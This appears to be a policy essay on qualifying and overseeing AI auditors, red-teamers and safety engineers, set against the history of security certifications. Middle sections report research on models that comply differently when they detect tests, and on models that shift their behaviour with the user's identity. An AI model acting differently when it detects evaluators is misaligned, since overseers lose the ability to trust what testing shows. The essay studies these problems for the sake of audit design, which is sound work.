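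A government could avoid some of these problems by employing the assessors itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework that relies on private assessors. It argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. But the proposed framework would let a company release its model if the government's AI testing centre missed a deadline, so the check would depend on the centre having enough staff. The Orange Book is a mixed precedent, because manufacturers could not choose among its government evaluators but still learned to write documents for them.

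### Who has done the audits so far

Research on AI auditing gives lawmakers few auditor qualifications to copy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) searched 4,259 documents for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, or how a system works with its surroundings. It found 58, and more than half of these did not specify an auditor's role. Most of those that used the word "auditor" did not indicate the person's position, qualifications or skills.

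People with different expertise often shared the work. In one audit of a system that reads medical scans, a radiologist and a data scientist had to review together every case the AI got wrong, because neither could have judged the errors alone. But it was often unclear who led an audit or answered for its conclusions. Developers of the audited system took part in 47% of the audits, and nearly three quarters of the documents described an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

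In aviation, outside auditors must complete a named training course in quality management. The European Union's AI Act also calls for audits, but Davis and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on who should be involved or what they should examine.

The review describes the research literature better than it describes the industry. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying one, and fewer than 30% dealt with general-purpose or generative systems. Its searches also date from November 2024, before much of the recent work on frontier models.

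Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, come closer to current practice. They examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, and scored how much each one disclosed:

| Did the report give any information about... | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| the auditors' expertise? | 12 |
| the auditors' background, such as their track record? | 3 |
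| their access to the system and their resources? | 7 |
| how they were chosen and paid? | 3 |

Readers of most of these reports could not tell whether the testers had spent a day or a month on the model, or whether the developer had removed its safeguards for them. The scores measure disclosure, so a badly run evaluation whose faults were disclosed could score higher than a good one with a sparse report. Developers reporting on their own models also have less reason to explain how they chose the evaluators.

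Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a standard summary of who did the work, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the result. An audit card helps readers notice when an auditor is unqualified, though it does not stop that person from doing the audit. It also takes little effort and could start immediately, because nobody has to agree on an exam first. Companies might object to naming individual testers, so the card can describe a team's background in general terms.

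### A credential with specialties

The fullest plan for qualifying auditors is in a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. Several of the 48 co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so the proposed rules would affect them too.

Under one proposal, outsiders with secure access to confidential information would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse of AI (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms (such as addiction to AI). Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do damage before its release if someone steals it or the company relies on it internally.

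Hardly anyone has all the knowledge needed to audit a frontier AI system, so under the plan a lead auditor takes responsibility for the audit and brings in specialists. For example, a large accountancy firm might work with a small group that knows how to test models. The lead auditor would need to see the specialists' findings and make sure that together they covered everything the audit required.

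An accreditation programme would show who is qualified for these roles. Much of it would certify individuals, who would all start with a foundational tier on AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, AI control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality management systems.

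Separate endorsements address the National Research Council's objection to treating varied work as a single occupation, but some would be harder to examine than others. Examiners in cybersecurity could draw on existing practical exams, while those in alignment would have to mark candidates on questions that researchers still argue about. The foundational tier would be the easiest part to test and sell, but employers might come to treat it as proof of far more than it covers, as some have with general security certificates.

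People without the credential could still take limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis. This is valuable because the runner-up in Lin and colleagues' experiment listed no certificate. Brundage and colleagues also hope to train graduate students and professors, who have many of the necessary skills and fewer ties to the industry. Governments might require accredited organisations for their own purchases. That would create demand quickly, as the US Defense Department's list did for security certificates, but it would also make any gaps in the exam matter much more.

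Red-teamers need permission as much as they need a qualification. AI companies' terms of service forbid many kinds of misuse, so a researcher who tries to make a model produce something dangerous may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a legal and contractual protection for people who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Testers would qualify by their conduct and wouldn't need a certificate. The proposal follows the practice that hackers and software companies developed for disclosing flaws. Brundage and colleagues also value loosely structured red-teaming because it can reveal failures that nobody anticipated.

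### Auditing the auditors

A credential is worth little if nobody revokes it for bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the standards, but the body could pay more than the civil service, which it would need to do to compete with AI companies for staff.

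The body would have many board members from outside both the AI industry and the audit industry. CREST lacked that independence when it had to judge one of its own member firms over leaked exam notes. The body would be harder for any single funder or government to control if it drew money from several sources and more than one government appointed its board.

Repeating some audits would be the most useful thing this body could do. Suppose one auditor finds 12 serious faults in a system and a second, working separately with the same access, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second auditor found half of the faults the first one found. If it also found half of all the faults in the system, there are about 20. Together the auditors found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither found. The real number is probably higher, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for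 everyone. Still, repeating an audit gives a rough idea of what an auditor overlooked, which a certificate or a single report does not.

Repeated audits would also provide evidence that the main security exams have never had. If accredited auditors regularly found more problems than unaccredited ones on the same systems, the credential would be justified. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, though auditors can agree because they learned the same mistakes.

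### How much an audit can promise

Two competent auditors can mean quite different things when they call a company safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor examines | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, the best of current practice |
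| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | No |
| 4 | Enough to rule out any important deception by the company | No |

The highest levels are difficult because an auditor has to know that nothing is missing. An employee could switch off a safeguard after the auditor leaves, or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Training auditors better would not solve this without better tools for monitoring the systems. The White House accord does not specify a level, so a company could presumably satisfy it with an audit at the lowest one.

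The plan also tries to keep audits from turning into box-ticking. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must hit a measured target tend to work on the measurement rather than on what it was meant to measure. Written standards take years to change, while AI systems can change within months. The plan would therefore fix the goals of an audit and let the auditor choose the methods, define what counts as failure, and widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. Each conclusion would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse when either changed materially. Windows NT's security rating might have misled fewer buyers if it had lapsed when they connected their machines to a network.

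Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that when auditors choose their own methods, a company can look for an auditor whose methods are lenient. To limit this, they propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts hold such shares that excluding them all might leave too few.

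Fees are a harder problem. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its income. If a firm audited all five leading laboratories and took no more than 10% of its income from each, it would have to earn at least half elsewhere. At 15%, it would need to earn at least a quarter elsewhere. Large accountancy firms could manage that, but a small group that only tests frontier models could not. A strict limit might exclude some of the people who know most about the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they judge, but under the accord the companies will still hire the auditors.

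### A desk inside the company

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can block an aircraft. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies to prove that a slowdown was real.

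Anthropic would go first in giving evaluators a desk, a badge and a laptop, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), which gives METR as an example of who might do the job. The evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This was the only one of the plan's three steps that Anthropic itself committed to. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, which include evaluators with "employee-like access", according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

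This would let evaluators see far more than a visiting auditor, who has to ask for documents without knowing which ones exist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, nevertheless calls Amodei's view "extremely naive" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

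But his second worry is that access to people will make evaluators less critical, because those who work beside the staff and join them for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator needs long conversations with engineers to understand a system, but those conversations also create loyalty. Replacing the evaluators every year or so would weaken the friendships, but each evaluator would leave soon after learning how the company worked. Another option is to have someone outside the building repeat part of their work.

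The third dispute is about what the public gets to read. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo says that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, since publishing a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Edwards makes the stronger point that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial. For example, a finding that a new training method is unsafe might be both proprietary and embarrassing.

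Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy for ordinary audits that would also work here. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would see the full report. The public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out. An evaluator could then refuse to endorse a misleading summary, and readers would learn something from the refusal.

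Even with good rules, there may not be enough people qualified to follow them. Chiodo believes an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role that none of them understands. If the six companies that signed the accord took this literally, each would need auditors who knew how to train a frontier model, secure it and test it for several kinds of danger. Most people who can do those things already work for an AI company. The auditors would also have to cope with models that may behave differently when they detect a test. An accreditation programme could make such people easier to identify, but training new ones would take longer than the accord allows for hiring them.

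## What does the security record predict for AI red-teamers and safety engineers?

The history of security certificates is a good guide to AI safety work only where the two fields are alike. They differ in how easily anyone can check a result, how few organisations hold the systems, how much of the work AI already does, and how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

### Checking the result

A penetration tester can prove they broke into a server because the client's engineers can repeat the attack. An AI red-teamer who gets a model to write a working computer virus can prove it in much the same way. Examiners can mark this kind of work fairly, which strengthens the case for an exam. But clients can also pay for results, as companies do with bug bounties, so they need an exam less.

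Neither a security tester nor an AI red-teamer can prove that nothing else is wrong. The ten professionals whom Lin and colleagues hired found 49 flaws between them, but no one found more than 13, so even the best missed about three quarters of them. Most of the flaws were found by only one or two people, so a clean report from any one tester would have been weak evidence that there were no flaws.

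Safety engineers face a harder version of this problem when they try to find out whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend. Weeks of good behaviour do not rule out such a goal, because the model may have noticed that it was being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that reasoning models sometimes change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and may comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. They also located activity inside the models that tracked this awareness, and were able to increase or decrease it. Engineers can use this method as a partial check, but only if they have access to the model's internals, and it could miss forms of awareness that nobody has located.

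Nobody can yet check a finding that a model has no hidden goals. This weakens the case for an exam for safety engineers, because the work that most needs a guarantee is also the hardest to examine.

### When the model recognises the tester

A server generally responds to an attack the same way whoever launches it, but a language model may not. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, gave Anthropic's Claude the same tasks while changing the user's apparent identity. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The user's name, email address and job appeared in the background information that Anthropic's coding tool gives the model. The tasks had nothing to do with who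 was asking. They included grading answers, handling requests that might be harmful, and predicting Claude's own behaviour in ethical dilemmas.

The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 out of 10. Some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they filled eight of the top ten places when Zhong and colleagues ranked people by overall effect. Stated confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users for 22 of 24 models from six families, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

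Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the change. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the written reasoning from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in less than 3% from the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful in the situations they tested. But it complicates plans for credentials, because invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the famous names. A certified auditor who logs in from an audit firm's address might see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees. A public register of auditors could make this worse, since models learn names from the web.

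Testers can work from ordinary accounts and repeat a test under several identities, and an examiner could check whether candidates think to do this. But there is no agreed solution to teach. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen. He said of models adapting to their users, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

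### Few employers and hidden evidence

Many companies that hire security staff cannot judge candidates' skills, so a certificate is a useful filter. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they already employ people who can judge a safety engineer's work, which weakens the case for a hiring credential. Those companies could also veto an exam for safety engineers by ignoring it, because it would have few other customers.

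The small number of AI companies strengthens the case for credentialing outside auditors or inspecting their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence, but much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers cannot retrace the argument, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. A credential, or a body that inspects auditors' work, is therefore more useful to them than to a client who can repeat a penetration tester's attack.

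Secrecy also makes checks on character more likely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetting people who need access to sensitive AI capabilities, as part of an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. This vetting would resemble the security clearance that CHECK testers hold, and neither would be evidence of skill.

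The same secrecy makes an exam harder to write. A job-task analysis depends on practitioners describing their jobs, and those who work on the most advanced models may not be free to give details.

### What AI leaves for people to do

Some versions of the ARTEMIS system that Lin and colleagues tested cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester. But during the experiment, a researcher watched the AI agents constantly, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. If the $18 covers only the software and every agent needs its own supervisor at $60 an hour, the total is $78 an hour, more than a person working alone. If one supervisor can watch four agents, the total falls to $33 an hour per agent.

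People will spend more of their time supervising attacks and checking the results. This is a reason to rely less on exams of manual skill, such as the OSCP, and more on tests of whether someone can catch an AI system's mistakes.

AI has made less progress on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the results useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

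Designing good tests is a large part of a safety engineer's work, so there is still a human skill to certify. But multiple-choice exams don't measure it well, and after a year of such rapid improvement in AI, an exam body could not count on people keeping their lead for long.

### How fast would a syllabus age?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. ISC2 updates its programmes every three years. Over 36 months, the trend would give

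36 ÷ 3.6 = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If the trend continued, the length of tasks that models can complete could grow about 1,000-fold between an exam outline's release and its expiry. The best public models can now complete tasks of about 27 hours, so they would reach about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Over three years, a 10% error would still compound, giving growth of about 550 times if the true pace is slower and 2,200 times if it is faster. The time horizons are less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by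 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. None of this shows that the trend will last another three years.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, each doubling in length added a roughly equal amount of difficulty. If that pattern continued to much longer tasks, a task 1,000 times as long (about ten doublings) would be ten equal steps harder, not 1,000 times as hard.

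The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would change just as fast but 18 months later. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case jobs would change more slowly than the chart suggests.

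Above all, the chart measures what models can do, not what a syllabus should teach people. Suppose an exam has 40 questions on lasting subjects, such as how to design an experiment or report a flaw responsibly, and 60 on current attacks and tools. If half of the still-current questions on attacks and tools go out of date each year, 7 or 8 of them are still good after three years, which leaves about 48 good questions out of 100. Revising the exam every year would keep that number from falling below 70. If half of the questions on attacks and tools went out of date every three years instead, the exam would still have 70 good questions after three years without revision.

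These figures are invented, and the real ones can't be derived from METR's chart. An exam body could find them by asking working red-teamers to review its old questions every year and counting how many questions had answers that had changed or no longer mattered.

As AI agents work on longer tasks, a syllabus probably suffers more from what it leaves out than from what it gets wrong. A red-teamer trained to judge single chatbot answers still knows something useful, but may not know how to examine what an agent did over several days. Rapid change weakens the case for long, detailed exams and for certificates that people can renew for years without another test, but it does much less to weaken the case for a short exam on subjects that stay relevant.

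### The 2013 criteria, job by job

By the criteria that the National Research Council set for security occupations in 2013, AI red-teamers are closer to being ready for professional status than safety engineers are:

| Criterion | AI red-teamers | AI safety engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | Test design and reporting last; attacks change quickly | Statistics and programming last; safety methods are unsettled |
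| Clear role | Fairly clear for attacks on a chatbot, less so for dangerous capabilities | Overlaps with research and ordinary model training |
| Career ladder tied to credentials | Could borrow from penetration testing | None; people advance through fellowships and references |
| Agreed ethics | Could borrow the rules for disclosing software flaws | No shared code with a body to enforce it |
| Evidence of deficiencies | Weak | Weak on skill, stronger on accountability |

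Even red-teamers have no agreed definition of good work. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming as the second most cost-effective of their priorities, though not among the ten most important. They would be unlikely to rank them so high on cost-effectiveness if satisfactory specifications already existed. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. The paper discloses this, and the research institute RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Irregular's commercial interest casts doubt on the exact ranking but not on the lack of specifications.

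It is also unclear whether AI red-teaming will become a separate occupation. Rob Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, writing as robtlee73, says he does not know whether AI security is a new field or an extension of the old one, "and neither does anyone else". He thinks it is roughly where computer security was in 1997, and estimates that a workforce structure takes 15 to 20 years to form around a new technology. But exams can arrive long before people agree on what the jobs are. In 1997, the CISSP was already three years old and the auditors' exam was 16.

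Many published evaluations do not describe the testers' expertise, but that omission is not evidence that the testers were bad at the work. The criteria therefore support a voluntary practical certificate for the narrow job of getting past the safeguards of commercial AI systems, but do not yet support requiring one.

Safety engineers meet almost none of the criteria in the table. Their strongest case concerns accountability, which the council counted as a possible deficiency. An employer can press them to release a model early, which is an argument for Sharma's licence but not for an exam.

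The council also warned of false certainty about who is best suited to a job. A board might check a launch decision less carefully because a certified engineer had approved it. A compulsory credential could also do serious harm by driving people out of the field. If 5% of a field of two to three thousand left, it would lose 100 to 150 people, perhaps including some of the few who can supervise others.

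### What to expect

If AI safety organisations do not publish their own exam soon, security bodies will define AI safety for most employers. Several already sell AI certificates, and ISC2 is preparing one. The precedent is the CISSP. Volunteers from the existing associations wrote it, and employers came to ask for it even in jobs it did not fit.

The prediction could fail because the leading laboratories hire based on past work and may never care about these certificates. It could also fail if governments adopt the specialist endorsements for auditors that Brundage and colleagues proposed. An early sign will be how much weight ISC2's exam outline gives to hidden goals, dangerous capabilities and the oversight of agents. If it gives them little, "AI security" will have kept the meaning that company security teams give it. A later sign will be which syllabus auditors cite when they have to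 show competence under the Illinois law in 2028.

If a government listed such certificates as qualifications, employers would use them to filter applicants, as happened in security under Directive 8570. The US Defense Department is the most likely to publish a list like this, because it already has a job role for people who test and evaluate AI. If it names particular certificates for that role, contractors will probably look for them when hiring, and some will demand one for related jobs too.

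The effect should be weaker this time because the department now also accepts degrees and courses. It may barely affect the frontier laboratories, which can judge candidates themselves. The effect would show up as a rise in adverts for AI testing jobs outside government that require a listed certificate.

Practical exams should predict a red-teamer's skill better than written exams, but this prediction has the least support from the security record. The National Research Council expected performance assessment to need more attention as credentials spread, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of exam since. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, even holders of the OSCP, a practical credential, varied widely. The main reasons for confidence are that a practical exam resembles the work and that AI models can now answer many written exams.

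An exam built around one fixed chatbot could still measure skill poorly, because candidates would share the prompts that beat it. A useful study would have red-teamers take both kinds of exam and then test the same unfamiliar system, while judges who don't know their scores rate their findings. It would need far more than ten participants. If the practical exam predicted those ratings no better than the other exam, its extra cost would be hard to justify.

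If governments make any credential compulsory, they will probably accredit or license audit firms first, and license individual engineers much later or not at all. Security bodies certified people long before anyone accredited testing firms, but those certificates were voluntary. Singapore's compulsory licence does not cover testers employed by a firm. A regulator can inspect a firm's contracts, insurance and conflicts of interest without first deciding what every engineer must know.

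Governments could license individual engineers before they approve audit firms if the public blamed a disaster on a named engineer, or if a legislature accepted Sharma's argument that engineers need a licence to resist their employers. They might also start to vet individuals for access to dangerous capabilities before they accredit any firm, which would control entry to some jobs without testing skill. An official list of approved audit firms would support the prediction that firms will come first. It would be refuted if, before any such list existed, a law made it an offence to build or test AI safeguards without a personal licence.
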